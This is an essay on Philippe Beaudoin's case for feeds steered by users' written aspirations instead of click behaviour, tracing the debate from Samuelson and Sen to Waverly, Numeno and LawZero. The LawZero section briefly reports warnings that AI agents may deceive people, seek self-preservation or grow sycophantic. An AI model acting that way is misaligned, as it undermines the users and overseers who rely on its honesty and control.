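# Philippe Beaudoin on aligning AI with human aspirations rather than revealed preferences

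## What counts as what a person wants: the debate before 2020

Philippe Beaudoin is a Montreal computer scientist and entrepreneur who argues that artificial intelligence should serve the aspirations people put into words, not the habits that software picks up by watching them. According to LawZero's biography, *Philippe Beaudoin*, he earned a doctorate in computer science from the Université de Montréal and worked as a senior engineer at Google, where he contributed to the recommendation systems in the Chrome browser. In 2016 he co-founded Element AI, which made AI for businesses, and in 2020 he co-founded Waverly, a social software start-up. He joined LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, in 2025.

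Economists and philosophers were arguing about what counts as what a person wants long before social media feeds existed, and Beaudoin's argument belongs to that dispute. People do one thing, say they want another, and on reflection may approve of neither. Feeds turned the question into an engineering decision, because anyone who builds software to give people what they want needs a working account of what that is.

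### How an engagement-based recommender works

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a user sees. On social media, most of these systems rank by engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, replies and time spent. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the procedure in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

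1. The platform records what each user does with each item: whether they click, like, comment or share, and how long they stay.
2. A statistical model uses those records to predict how a given user will respond to an item they have not yet seen. Roughly, it looks at how similar users responded to similar items.
3. The software sorts the available items by predicted response and puts the highest at the top. The user reacts to the new feed, and the reactions go back into the records.

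Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical study of these systems, fits the procedure into a longer pipeline. Moderation first removes items that break the rules, a filter then cuts what may be millions of items to about 500, and after the ranking a last pass adjusts the order, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen. Brown also reproduces a simplified scoring formula from Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray, in which Pr stands for "probability of":

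Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

With these weights, a 5% chance of a share adds as much to an item's score as a 50% chance of a like. The score also depends on more than engagement, because its negative terms penalise kinds of content that the platform has judged bad in general. But no term represents whether this particular user will be glad to have seen the item.

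Platforms rely on engagement because a click arrives within seconds and for every item. A company may care whether its users are still happy in a year, but nobody can trace that back to one post. Engineers know that engagement is a proxy. YouTube ranked by clicks until 2012, got a flood of misleading thumbnails, and switched to expected watch time. Netflix first predicted users' star ratings, which is closer to asking people what they like, and later adopted a more complex method. The R Street Institute (2025) still describes platforms as using engagement data and user behaviour to decide what appears in a feed.

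An example with invented numbers shows the effect that the choice of objective (the quantity a system is built to maximize) can have. A platform shows each of two items to 1,000 users, then asks those who clicked on an item whether they approve of having spent their time on it.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who click | 30% | 12% |
| Share of those who approve afterwards | 10% | 80% |
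| Clicks per 1,000 users | 300 | 120 |
| Clicks approved of afterwards | 30 | 96 |
| Place when the objective is clicks | first | second |
| Place when the objective is approval | second | first |

Item A does attract more clicks, so the ranking by clicks is not mistaken, and better predictions would only put A first with more confidence. A mixed objective may not help much either. If the platform gives one point per click and *w* extra points per approved click, A scores 300 + 30*w* and B scores 120 + 96*w*, so B overtakes A only once *w* exceeds about 2.7. Somebody has to choose *w*, and the right value cannot be worked out from the click records.

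### Three kinds of preference

A *revealed preference* is a want that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. In the example, the users reveal a preference for A. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, whether or not they have thought it over. An *endorsed preference* is a want that the person approves of having after reflection.

Stated preferences can differ from endorsed ones, though both seem to contrast with clicks. Suppose item A is celebrity gossip and item B is a long article on climate science. One user, asked at sign-up to tick some interests, ticks gossip because she has been reading it all week. Her stated preference for A matches her clicks, but if she thought about it she might wish she didn't want it. Another user ticks science because it looks better, though he doesn't much prefer B, even on reflection. The approval figures in the table are also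 answers to a question, so they reflect endorsement only as far as people thought before answering. Brown, drawing on the psychologist Paul Slovic, adds that people sometimes construct a preference when asked for it, having had none beforehand.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) lay out the possible conflicts in a grid. A person may like or dislike something, and may also like or dislike having that reaction. A film someone likes but wishes they didn't is a guilty pleasure, and a click doesn't distinguish it from a film they are glad to like. Item A is a guilty pleasure for most of the people who clicked it.

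### Samuelson and Sen on choice and welfare

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 out of scientific caution. Economists had stopped treating utility as a measurable psychological quantity, but Samuelson complained that even the most modern theory still showed traces of that idea. He wanted a theory of the consumer based only on prices and purchases.

In revealed preference theory, a shopper who buys basket *x* at prices *p*, when basket *y* would have cost no more (*p·x* ≥ *p·y*), reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. For the theory to hold, the same shopper must not buy *y* at other prices when *x* is affordable. With enough such observations, an economist can map a person's preferences without asking the person anything. Samuelson wrote in 1948 that the consumer "by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", but added the condition "if there is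 such a consistent pattern". According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he also wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off.

Amartya Sen attacked that step from choice to welfare. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he pointed out that if economists define preference as whatever a person chooses, and utility as a number attached to preference, then anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, the "raving altruist" as much as the egoist. The result is true by definition, so we can't learn from it how anyone's life is going. Sen argued that the approach presumes too little, because there are sources of information about preference and welfare besides choice, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

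Sen's best-known passage, reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), says that economists expected a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done and describe their actual behaviour. Sen concluded that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He suggested letting people rank whole preference orderings, so that someone could prefer to have different preferences from the ones they act on.

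An engagement-based feed relies on something very like the single ordering. Brown imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops for twelve seconds on the next. The user may enjoy such videos and want more, or may have found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or looked up because their spouse was talking. The system records twelve seconds in every case. Brown argues that telling these cases apart requires the "introspection and discussion" that Sen recommended in 1977.

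### Frankfurt on wanting to want

Sen showed that a person's choices can differ from what is good for them. In a 1971 essay on free will, which lecture notes from Pomona College quote at length, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered an account of what happens inside a person when this occurs. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain first-order desire. He most emphasized a kind of second-order desire he called a second-order *volition*, in which a person wants a desire to be the one that actually moves them to act.

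Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving, to understand patients better, but does not want to act on it. He then compares two addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug, wants not to act on the craving, and takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt allows this addict to say that the force behind the act is not their own. The other addict, whom he calls a wanton, has the same craving but does not care whether it leads to action. An observer who saw only the drug-taking would assign both addicts the same revealed preference, even though only the unwilling addict is acting against a preference they endorse.

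Brown cites an experiment that bears on how common the unwilling addict's position is among ordinary software users. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) gave people a tool for setting screen-time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end of the experiment, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This is decent evidence of a moderate gap between what people do and what they would choose for themselves in advance.

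Frankfurt's account doesn't establish which desire should prevail. The Pomona notes ask whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants, and why one should stop at the second order. Someone whose upbringing taught them to be ashamed of a harmless pleasure may sincerely disapprove of it and be no better off for giving it up. Frankfurt also saw harm in reflection. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) described how people who notice their own feelings can come to approve or disapprove of them and may want to be different, and he warned that this inner division impairs spontaneity and can lead to psychological disorders.

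### Russell and Gabriel on what AI should follow

The same problem arose in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend for them. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty is meant to make the machines safer, because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. Behaviour here includes instructions and complaints as well as purchases.

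Russell recognised that people can choose badly. When a Go champion plays a losing move, a machine should infer the champion's aim using some model of how people make mistakes, rather than conclude that the champion wanted to lose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that Russell acknowledged how hard this inference is, and objects that AI researchers often adopt the assumption from economics that people at least approximately maximise expected utility.

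Behaviour alone may not show which parts of it are errors. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) gives the example of a smoker who is trying and failing to quit, whom a model of rational choice may treat as preferring to smoke. That preference and a failed attempt to quit both predict smoking. More evidence helps, such as the smoker buying nicotine patches, but a machine still needs an assumption about whether buying the patches or smoking is the lapse.

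In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asks what an AI system should be aligned with and distinguishes six possible targets.

| Target | The system does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I tell it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | what I mean it to do | my intentions may be misinformed or harmful |
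| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour shows I prefer | addiction, malice, and wants that have shrunk to fit a deprived life |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if rational and informed | nobody observes these directly, and they may still be harmful |
| Interests | what is objectively good for me | science cannot observe a person's good directly |
| Values | what it morally ought to do | people's moral beliefs differ widely |

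Gabriel also identifies technical limits of revealed preferences that bear on Russell's plan. Many different sets of goals will fit any given record of behaviour, and the record contains little about rare situations such as emergencies. Gabriel proposes combining the targets under principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. A text in which users say how they would like their feed to treat them, such as the manifesto Beaudoin later proposed, doesn't fit neatly into any one row. It expresses an intention, and if the writer has thought hard, it may also be evidence of an informed preference.

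### The case for behaviour

Behaviour is still useful evidence of what people want, and it has advantages over what they say. It is plentiful and takes no effort from the user, whereas a questionnaire interrupts people and many will not finish it. It is also harder to fake. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, describes people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger at every meal, or who want a town centre with independent bookshops but buy their books online. Behaviour can also reveal wants that people could not have listed. Carey Morewedge, a marketing professor who criticises relying on behaviour too heavily, acknowledges this in a 2024 article republished by Insights@Questrom, giving the example of a trip to Montenegro that the traveller didn't know they wanted.

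There is also a moral argument for deferring to people's choices, since anyone who overrides them in the name of true preferences claims to know those preferences better than the chooser does. Thoma (2020) credits economists' habit of deferring to choice with a liberal humility about other people's interests, but adds that people choose differently in different contexts for no reason that seems to matter, which makes it hard to say which choice to defer to.

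How much these advantages are worth depends, I think it is fair to say of the whole debate, on what the behaviour costs.

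## The argument for aspirations and the written manifesto, 2020 to 2023

Beaudoin thinks the behaviour that feeds learn from does people a great deal of harm, and his first evidence was his own experience. In *Waverly is a discovery engine for your better self*, an interview on the website of the automation company Wrk, he told Patrick Bourke that he used to be addicted to his phone and could spend hours on a feed, a habit he learned to call doomscrolling. Comments would provoke him into typing angry replies, and he ended up judging people outside his online "tribe". He said he still doomscrolls some evenings and still clicks on videos when he wishes he were doing concentrated work.

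In 2020 he founded a company, Waverly, to work on the problem. Patriquin (2020) reports in *Element AI co-founder's new startup secures $1.25 million in pre-seed funding* that the idea came from conversations with Tristan Harris, a former Google colleague who founded the Center for Humane Technology, about how nice it would be if Google's products took people's well-being into account. In its launch statement, *AI entrepreneur Philippe Beaudoin announces new Montreal based start up* (2020), Waverly promised software that would let people express to it "thoughtful, nuanced preferences, in everyday language".

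### The premises

Beaudoin made his case over the next three years in interviews, posts and a book chapter. Put together, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Platforms watch what users do, and tune the feed to maximize a measure that the platform has chosen.
2. What users do includes lapses that they regret.
3. Users differ in their aims, so no single corrected measure would suit them all.
4. Only asking reveals how someone wants a task automated.
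5. AI can now understand the answer.

Therefore a feed should take its direction from what users write about their aspirations, and not from a record of what they did.

The first premise is the least controversial. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the start-up site Product Hunt, Beaudoin said that all platforms tune their recommenders to maximize a "metric-of-the-day" that the company believes drives revenue. Engagement-based feeds do work this way, apart from penalties for clickbait and the like. One participant asked how companies that depend on engagement could adopt his approach. Beaudoin answered that somebody first had to demonstrate that a different kind of algorithm was possible, and that he believed a platform could be fun without being unhealthily addictive. This is a reasonable plan for a start-up, but it leaves open whether a large platform would give up any revenue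 to follow its example.

One man's bad evenings are weak evidence about other people, but the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues also supports the second premise. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) formalizes it. Each user in its model has two utility functions, one for their end goals and one that describes what they actually choose, and a recommender that learns from engagement learns the second. The first, called "enrichment", can represent stated preferences, long-term benefits or other things the user values for their own sake. Beaudoin can't treat these as interchangeable, because his proposal works only if what people write is a good guide to their long-term benefit and the other things they value.

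People also engage with things they dislike for reasons other than weakness of will. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) gives the example of outrage, which many users deplore but still respond to. They may be giving in to an impulse, but they may also have no better option, or may underestimate how much outrage harms them over time. Asking users what they want helps in the first two cases, but those who underestimate the harm have no reason to object to outrage in a written manifesto.

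The third premise is weaker than it looks if it concerns only taste. A platform could pursue the single objective of user approval and still show people different feeds, by predicting approval separately for each user. Ranking by average approval instead would push celebrity gossip down even for the minority who are glad to have read it.

Differences of purpose are harder to handle this way. In an essay on recommender systems that predates Waverly, Vendrov and Nixon imagined people telling a recommender in ordinary language that they wanted to become fitter, get into college or spend more time with friends. Someone who wanted more time with friends might approve of every article they read in an evening and still regret spending the evening reading. Even a personalized score for each article would not capture that. They also suggested a simpler remedy than free text, a monthly summary of how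 users had divided their time between, for example, politics and entertainment, with a way to set the division they would prefer. This would address how much time users spent on each kind of content, but not much else.

Beaudoin told Bourke that there is no way to know how a person really wants something automated "unless the system asks you". Taken literally, this fourth premise is false. People who set limits on their own phones reveal something about their aims without stating them, and Stuart Russell's proposed machines would look for such clues. But a machine could watch the smoker for a long time without learning whether they are trying to quit, and asking is quick and usually informative. The argument still works with the weaker claim that asking is often the best available evidence.

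The fifth premise was uncertain in 2020, though Beaudoin says in the Product Hunt session that he knew the language software of the time was good enough to build Waverly. Progress in language models has since made it the safest of the five. Vendrov and Nixon had already argued that it would be useful if true, because language carries more information per second than any other signal a person can give a machine. They added, more speculatively, that people learn their values partly from stories and moral claims, so language may also represent those values unusually well.

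The list also rests on a view of human nature. Beaudoin told Bourke that the algorithms he has in mind can exist only if designers start from the principle that "people are good — not lazy". In the second half of the interview, Wrk's *Waverly is a discovery engine for your better self part two*, he recalled that "Users are lazy" was a popular saying in big technology companies. People who worked on recommendation algorithms often told him that Waverly was not a recommendation engine, because they assumed that such an engine tracks behaviour.

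If people are "good", their aspirations deserve to steer a feed, and if they are "not lazy", they will take the trouble to write those aspirations down. Facebook once offered a test of the second claim by letting users rank particular friends' posts higher. Most users presumably had aspirations, but Vendrov and Nixon report that almost nobody used such settings, because creating and managing them took too much thought.

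### A living manifesto

Beaudoin and Alexander Butler state the proposal most fully in *Empathetic AI and Personalization Algorithms*, a chapter of the book *Convergence* (2023). Butler worked on quantum technology at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The chapter opens with Tim Berners-Lee's hope that the World Wide Web, which he invented, would help people work together. Beaudoin and Butler ask why anger dominates online discussion instead, and attribute this partly to human psychology and partly to what platforms show people.

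Beaudoin and Butler's remedy is a "living manifesto", a text in which users name the topics, people, formats and moments that matter to them, and which they keep revising. Language software uses it to build the feed. Patriquin had described the 2020 manifesto as a guidebook of likes and dislikes. Beaudoin and Butler go further in the chapter, arguing that the feed should reflect both how users behave and "how they aspire to behave". Such a manifesto is close to a written version of Frankfurt's second-order volitions. They also discuss quantum computing, the book's other subject, but the case for the manifesto doesn't depend on it.

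A short manifesto might read like this (the example is invented):

> I want to understand climate science well enough to explain it to my daughter. Show me researchers and reporters who explain how they know things, including some I disagree with. Give me long articles on weekday evenings. A bit of celebrity gossip is fine on Saturday mornings. I'd like to finish what I start reading, and to stop answering strangers in anger.

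Suppose the software has to rank the same two items as before, celebrity gossip (A) and a long article on climate science (B). On a Tuesday evening B comes first, because it fits the topic, format and time described in the manifesto, and nothing there supports showing gossip on a weekday. On Saturday morning A can come first. Ranking by clicks would put A first on both days, and ranking by average approval would put B first. Ranking by the manifesto suits this reader better than either method, and the software can do it without watching the reader's behavior.

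The manifesto still leaves the software to weigh the reader's wishes against one another. Suppose the choice is between a short, excellent piece on climate science and a long, dull one. The reader has asked for long articles and for real understanding without ranking the two, so the software has to rank them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) still lists among the open questions how users weigh their values against one another and how to turn those priorities into a ranking. But the reader can add a line saying that quality matters more than length, while a user who dislikes the weights in an engagement formula can't correct them this way.

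The software can only partly satisfy the second line of the sample, because it can look for articles that cite evidence but can't confirm that the evidence is sound. Beaudoin accepts this limitation. BetaKit's *Waverly and the broken internet* quotes him as recommending "a reasonable doubt" towards any AI start-up that says it has found a way to evaluate truth.

The method also does nothing to make a manifesto generous. Another user could sincerely ask for daily proof that the other political party is corrupt, and would get it. The chapter starts with the problem of social division, but its remedy reduces division only to the extent that people aspire to be less divided. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that people are good. Beaudoin's own story, in which he was ashamed of his tribalism, is only weak evidence for that claim, because many people are proud of theirs.

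### What a manifesto gives away

Beaudoin and Butler claim that a feed of this kind needs no other data about the user. Four lines of text are much less to collect than years of clicks and pauses, and the user knows exactly what the lines contain. In practice the software would probably need a little more, such as a list of articles the user has already seen.

But a manifesto is intimate data. The company learns from the sample that its writer has a daughter, worries about the climate and has trouble with anger, which an advertiser would have had to infer from browsing. Vendrov and Nixon warned that a system able to serve people's long-term goals can also work its way deep into their lives. Patriquin reported that Waverly's early plan was to earn money by selling content providers access to its users, which makes the worry more concrete. Waverly could do this without handing over anyone's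 manifesto, but users' privacy still depends on what the company does with the text, and collecting only a small amount of data doesn't prevent misuse.

The chapter also makes the bolder claim that such a feed cannot exploit people's unconscious flaws because the text does not show them. This builds on the sound idea that an engagement-based system can find a weakness the user has never noticed, because it leads to clicks, while a manifesto contains only what the user thought to include.

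The feed selects articles written elsewhere, however. Beaudoin told Bourke that authors who want to succeed on social media need a sensational title and a text that provokes enough emotion for readers to share it. A feed that picks from such articles will pass on some of that provocation, and an alarmist piece on melting ice could satisfy every line of the sample. Beaudoin hopes that better algorithms will bring attention back to careful writers. This might happen if feeds like his became large enough to change what authors find worth writing, but it would not protect the first users.

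A manifesto can also reveal its writer's weaknesses, including some the writer did not mean to disclose. Someone who asks for help to stop replying angrily to strangers, for example, reveals what kind of post will provoke them. Vendrov and Nixon made the general point that an objective that lets a company reduce anger also lets it increase anger. A better defence of the manifesto would be that software that ranks posts by how well they fit the text, and never learns from clicks, gets no reward for finding a weakness. That defence holds only as long as the company does not add engagement back into the objective.

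### Effort, influence and flattering goals

Beaudoin and Butler concede that writing a manifesto is hard work, and propose that AI prompt users to reflect so that nobody has to start from an empty page. This would help more with the writing than with the reflecting, which is the tiring part. Users would still have to reflect for the text to express a preference they endorse and not just the first thing that came to mind. A feed ranked by clicks works immediately without this effort, and the people with the most to gain from a manifesto may be those who open the app late at night, when they are tired.

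Prompting leads to the second difficulty they concede, that an AI helping someone write a manifesto could sway what that person writes. They reply that existing feeds also influence people, without even trying to make them aware of it. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that the manifesto may be no worse. The manifesto also has a disadvantage, because its influence is harder for the user to object to. Someone whom a feed has drawn into three hours of gossip can still look back and object, because their own idea of a good evening is intact. If a writing assistant has shifted that idea, the user will approve of the resulting feed.

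Ruling out all influence would be too strict, because people seldom work out their aspirations alone. Brown describes an unhappy lawyer who realises she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. In another example, a mother asks her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. Both questions help to form a desire, and neither looks like manipulation. But the mother knows her son and wants him to do well, whereas a company has a stake in the answer, for instance if it prefers to serve aspirations that its existing articles can satisfy. How much this matters depends partly on how strongly AI suggestions affect what people write, which researchers have since measured.

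Brown also suggests that being oneself takes some commitment over time, and that a person who decides every week who to become would not seem authentic to us. People need to be able to revise a manifesto when they outgrow the aims in it. But if revising it takes no effort, a user can delete the line about gossip one day and restore it the next, and the text will reflect their impulses about as closely as clicks did.

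People may also state flattering goals that they do not hold. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found something similar with email. Participants named urgency as the main reason they wanted AI help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with, and they underestimated the influence of effort. The study's explanation is that urgent emails come to mind easily, and that needing help with an urgent task sounds more professional than wanting to avoid mental work. The gap was smaller among participants who were comfortable with AI, apparently because they felt less need to justify themselves. If that is right, a private manifesto should be more honest than a public one. But privacy won't stop people from flattering themselves, and a product's request for their "better self" is likely to encourage it.

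Beaudoin could partly answer this by saying that an aspiration is not a forecast, so a reader who asks for climate science and then opens the gossip may still have meant it. The manifesto is meant to bridge that gap between aspiration and behaviour. But someone who asked for climate science only because it sounded good would leave the same record. To tell the two apart, the software would have to detect that the articles go unread and ask the reader about it, which requires some of the behavioural data that the chapter says it can do without.

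## Waverly, Numeno and LawZero, 2022 to 2026

Waverly's first public app did use some data of that kind. Waverly (2022) announced the free iPhone app on 17 October 2022 and said that its AI "continuously learns from user interactions". In the same announcement, Beaudoin said that AI should help people and not track them. The two statements are compatible if the interactions were deliberate. According to *Curate a feed with AI*, a Product Hunt newsletter item, users could train the app by saving articles to a feed, and saving an article is a more deliberate choice than pausing on a video for twelve seconds. But Waverly didn't list the interactions it learned from, and they may have included ordinary clicks.

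### Waves and prompts

Users of the app wrote a *wave*, which Beaudoin described to Bourke as a short paragraph on anything they were curious about, why it mattered to them, where they liked to read about it and whom they trusted on it. A journal entry, a research paper or a collection of quotations could also serve as a wave. The software inferred the need the text expressed and any preferences the wording implied, then searched a library of more than 10,000 publications, blogs and newsletters for articles to meet that need. It refreshed the feed every day, and users who didn't like the results could rewrite the wave.

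Suppose a parent writes: "My daughter is nine and wants to know how anyone can tell what the weather was like a thousand years ago." A keyword search might return children's weather pages. Software that can interpret the sentence should look for clear explanations of tree rings and ice cores, though neither term appears in it. But the wave does nothing about the hour the same parent spends on celebrity gossip in another app. Beaudoin hoped people would open Waverly instead of TikTok or Instagram, but whether they did still depended on the habits he wanted to help them escape.

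In his launch post on Product Hunt, Beaudoin compared waves to the prompts people type into image generators. Users could read the prompts of friends or well-known users, edit them and use them for their own feeds. The newsletter mentions shared waves called "Understanding Consciousness" and "Parenting for New Parents". Copying reduces the effort of writing, one of the main difficulties with the manifesto. But a copied wave expresses its first author's aims, so following one without ever editing it is much like subscribing to a magazine.

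The comparison with image generators doesn't extend to errors. A person can see at once that a picture doesn't match the prompt, but a reader can't see the better articles the software passed over. Waverly called its algorithm transparent, and users could read and change the text that steered their feed. But Waverly controlled how the software turned that text into a ranking, and it described no way for users to check this step.

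During the launch, Beaudoin told Chris Messina, who had worked on Google+ while Beaudoin worked on Chrome, that Messina's essay "The Social Agent" had influenced his path. In it, Messina imagined a browser that would act for its user in a complicated information environment.

In its launch post, Waverly promised to fight misinformation and echo chambers as well as distraction. The promise about misinformation is hard to reconcile with Beaudoin's remark to BetaKit that nobody was close to building software that evaluates truth. Without such software, Waverly could reduce misinformation only through its choice of sources and its users' judgment. A wave that named only sources from one political camp would create an echo chamber, as would a partisan manifesto.

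### Who would pay

A participant on Product Hunt asked Beaudoin about companies that depend on engagement, counting subscription services such as Netflix among them, and wondered whether appealing to people's "better angels" could be just as engaging. Beaudoin said his team had faced the business model question from the first day. He said social networks' dependence on engagement was why none had opened a marketplace where users could choose among other companies' algorithms.

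Waverly would start with knowledge workers, who Beaudoin thought suffered most from lacking control over their feeds. That choice partly avoids the dependence on engagement, because an employer may pay for software that gets staff to useful information quickly and has no reason to want them to linger. Waverly named one business customer at launch, the Montreal market intelligence firm Phar, which was deploying the app to its employees and customers. But an employee who writes a wave about competitors is pursuing the firm's aims. Those may also be the employee's own, though the phrase "market intelligence assistant" in the launch announcement suggests a different aim from the "better self" of the earlier interviews.

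### From readers to businesses

Waverly then moved towards social networks. According to a board biography of Beaudoin from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, the company used generative and conversational AI to let people curate content, write posts, control their feeds and build communities. Waverly's Product Hunt page has the tagline "Playful social spaces for the infinitely curious", but its description is aimed at businesses that want to add feeds, forums or group messaging to their own applications, all of which they could customize in ordinary language. A forum's owner could presumably write one instruction for everybody, so a member who disagreed with it would have less control than the author of a wave.

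The company later changed its name to Numeno. According to a speaker biography from a Turkish AI event, the company's technology let any business personalize every customer interaction without training data. The biography still described the company's founding goal as building transparent systems that people can influence. The tool directory page *What is Waverly?* lists online shops, games, financial services and marketing among the technology's uses.

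Numeno's documentation for programmers, *Persona Typescript API*, explains how the service works and lists Beaudoin's account as a collaborator. Its sample texts are invented.

1. The business creates a *persona* and gives it some opening text, such as "New subscriber, signed up for the science newsletter".
2. It sends descriptions of what the user does in the app, such as "Opened three celebrity stories after 11 p.m. and read each to the end". Numeno uses these to build models of the user that change over time.
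3. It asks Numeno to personalize some part of the product, such as the articles on the home page.

For articles, the business can connect the persona to a second service. Numeno's *Article Recommender Typescript API* describes a feed as a set of "streams", each a search query with chosen topics, included or excluded sources, and a volume control. A wave would translate easily into streams. With a persona attached, though, the feed also changes as the user interacts with it.

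Behaviour is a central input to Numeno, whose stated purpose is to fit software to each user's "preferences and habits". The directory's promise of "No Data Needed" seems to mean that a business needs no stored dataset or model training, since descriptions of behaviour, such as what somebody read at 11 p.m., are data.

| | Waverly app | Numeno |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the opening text | the reader | the business |
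| What the system learns from later | edits to the wave, saved articles, other interactions | the business's descriptions of user activity |
| What it produces | a daily feed of articles | whatever the business wants to personalize |
| Who can change the instructions | the reader | the business |

Beaudoin does not appear to have discussed what this change means for his original argument, so any conclusion is an inference. Numeno's design doesn't refute the argument, because a business could paste a user's own manifesto into the persona and report that the user opened the gossip stories after asking for fewer of them. A language model can interpret that report as describing a lapse, which a count of clicks can't convey. But nothing in the interface requires the business to ask users anything, and a shop trying to sell more has little reason to report their regrets. The most likely explanation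 for the change is that businesses were easier to charge than readers, so the product came to serve what businesses wanted. The change is some evidence that few people would pay for a feed built on their aspirations, though start-ups change direction for many reasons.

Neither Waverly nor Numeno seems to have published user numbers or any test of whether readers were happier with their feeds. The Product Hunt page shows 401 followers and one review, and the page for Numeno's persona library showed no downloads in the week it covered. This is weak evidence of low use, because a follower isn't necessarily a user and a business could connect to the service without the library. Waverly demonstrated, as Beaudoin had wanted, that somebody could build a different kind of recommender, but it remained untested whether people would keep using one and be glad they did.

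### LawZero and prediction without goals

In 2025 LawZero appointed Beaudoin Senior Director, Research. Its scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who co-founded Element AI with him. Beaudoin's LawZero biography presents the move as a continuation of Waverly. According to the biography, he changed direction in 2020, when he realised that technologies claiming to "understand us better" were reinforcing people's worst habits, and he now aims to help design AI that recognises and supports human flourishing. The Org, a directory of companies' staff, gives him the same post and still lists him as chief executive of Numeno.

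LawZero's central project takes a very different approach from Waverly's. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues warned that AI agents may deceive people or pursue goals that nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without trying to change it. Beaudoin did not co-write the paper, and he doesn't seem to have published an account of how the project relates to aspirations.

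LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system whose core is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the predictor might return 0.05. Two features of its training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals.

- *Contextualization* separates facts from things people have said. Measurements and mathematical proofs enter the training data as facts. "Red is the best color" enters as something a particular person said, so the predictor learns to explain such remarks and not to imitate them.
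- *Consequence invariance* means that training never rewards the predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. LawZero's illustration is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then, playing for Brazil, throws the game. A predictor rewarded for such results might learn to steer events.

A feed tuned for engagement thoroughly violates the second condition, because the company keeps whatever changes make people click more and so selects the software for its effects on them. LawZero also objects to ordinary assistants, arguing that training them to please users makes them sycophantic. The same objection would apply to an assistant that helps people write manifestos. If users rate its help, they will probably rate it higher for calling their aspirations admirable than for asking whether they mean them.

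But the predictor wouldn't serve anyone's aspirations by itself. Given the sample manifesto from the previous section, it would treat the text as evidence that a parent had said they wanted to understand climate science. Someone could then ask how likely the parent is to be glad, a month from now, to have spent Tuesday evening on a given article. Suppose the predictor returned 0.7 for the long climate article and 0.2 for the celebrity gossip. It wouldn't try to get the parent to open either one. A person would still have to decide that gladness after a month was the right thing to predict, and write the rule that shows the article with the higher number. The predictor would also have to infer gladness from what people say and do, which is the problem Sen and Russell dealt with.

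LawZero accepts that its method yields a predictor that is "neither sycophant nor schemer" but is not committed to moral principles either. The predictor could estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle, so it might help people recognize human flourishing. Whoever decides how to use its answers would have to support that flourishing.

LawZero's system also differs from Waverly in who controls it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a safety check then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm. The check compares that risk with the risk of giving no answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it is riskier by more than a set threshold. The designers decide what counts as harm and set the threshold. This makes sense for toxins, but in a reading feed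 it would let the designers overrule the aspirations that Waverly's founder wanted users to set for themselves.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, and nothing in the training rewards that. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor, and LawZero is now researching such agents. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that Bengio thinks the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be so sound in practice, and some fear it will come too late to matter. If Bengio is right, an agent advised by an honest predictor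 might one day pursue a user's written aspirations, which would be close to what Messina imagined. LawZero's *Research* describes more immediate uses in overseeing other AI systems and helping scientists.

### Written requests on Instagram and Threads

Large platforms have meanwhile begun to accept written instructions, though there is no sign that Beaudoin's work influenced them. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced the December launch of "Your Algorithm" for short videos in the United States. By June 2026 the feature covered all of Instagram and was available worldwide in English. Users see an AI-written summary of the topics Instagram has inferred they like, and can type in what they want more or less of. Some recommended posts carry a label, such as "From Running", showing the interest behind the recommendation.

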